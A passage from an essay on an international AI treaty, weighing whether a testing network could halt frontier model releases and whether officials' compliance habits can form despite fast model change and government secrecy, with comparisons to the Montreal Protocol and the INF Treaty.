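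But the existing network is a poor basis for such a power. China is not a member, and even the British and American institutes can't stop a release in their own countries. Officials would also be carrying out a decision made abroad, rather than applying a national statute as they ordinarily do. For a first treaty, having national authorities decide with foreign testers present seems more likely to become routine. The parties could give the network more power later if they came to trust its judgment.

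The power to halt a run also requires more certainty than testers can offer. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science and quote UK AISI's view that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They describe two positions on who should bear that uncertainty. One would require convincing evidence of danger before anyone intervenes, and the other would make developers prove safety first. The sample clause instead lists particular failures, which avoids choosing between the two positions but misses any danger not on the list.

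### Can habits form as fast as models change?

By the time officials have absorbed a rule about one kind of AI system, companies may be building another. The land mine campaign took about six years to get from a meeting in Washington to a treaty, and Goodman and Jinks thought of this kind of change as taking decades. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best openly downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones.

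The best reply is that officials need to absorb the procedure, not the technical details. The steps of giving notice, testing and explaining a decision can stay the same for twenty years while the thresholds and the tests themselves change. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments kept the same meetings and reporting while they tightened the limits on chemicals. Professional routines can also form before a treaty exists. UK AISI was regularly testing unreleased models within months of its founding, and its plan for good practice could prepare engineers for duties that no government has yet imposed.

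This reply answers only part of the objection. A procedure that changes its thresholds too often will fail Fuller's test of constancy, and Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to revise them as often as every couple of months. New routines are also untested, and an official who has processed a few notices without trouble may not insist on the next one when a minister says national survival is at stake. In its early years, the treaty would have to rely mainly on inspection and penalties, and a single breach in that period could end it.

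### Can habits form in secret?

Governments that see frontier models as weapons will classify test results, limit which scientists may travel and keep foreign testers out. Each step would reduce the contact through which officials might come to share an understanding of the rule. Even a close ally lost access in September 2026, though Washington restored it after only 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. China and the United States trust each other much less than close allies do.

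A treaty can require some of the contact that secrecy would otherwise prevent. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile plants in each other's countries, even though both governments had secrets to protect there. The sample clause likewise brings in foreign testers without handing over the code or the model, but a government might still fear what they could learn from using the model.

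Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for test results: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with at least one outside reviewer would approve each restriction, and its members would sign a public log of what kind of material they withheld and when they would reconsider. Under a treaty, the other parties' testers could see a serious flaw at once. The public would learn that a test had taken place and get the details after the flaw was fixed. Legislators could then ask questions about a result they had not seen, as American senators did about the Pentagon's treaty review in 2001.

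Officials can also internalize a rule inside a secret organization. The Pentagon clears classified programs for treaty compliance through a special channel. But when officials on each side work separately, they come to interpret the same text differently, and neither side finds out until a dispute begins.

Secrecy is the harder of the two objections, because more time would not solve it. If a government concealed a military training run from its own national authority, the authority would send no notice and no foreign tester would arrive. Foreign intelligence agencies might detect a large data center from its power supply and cooling equipment, but they would struggle to tell what it was training.
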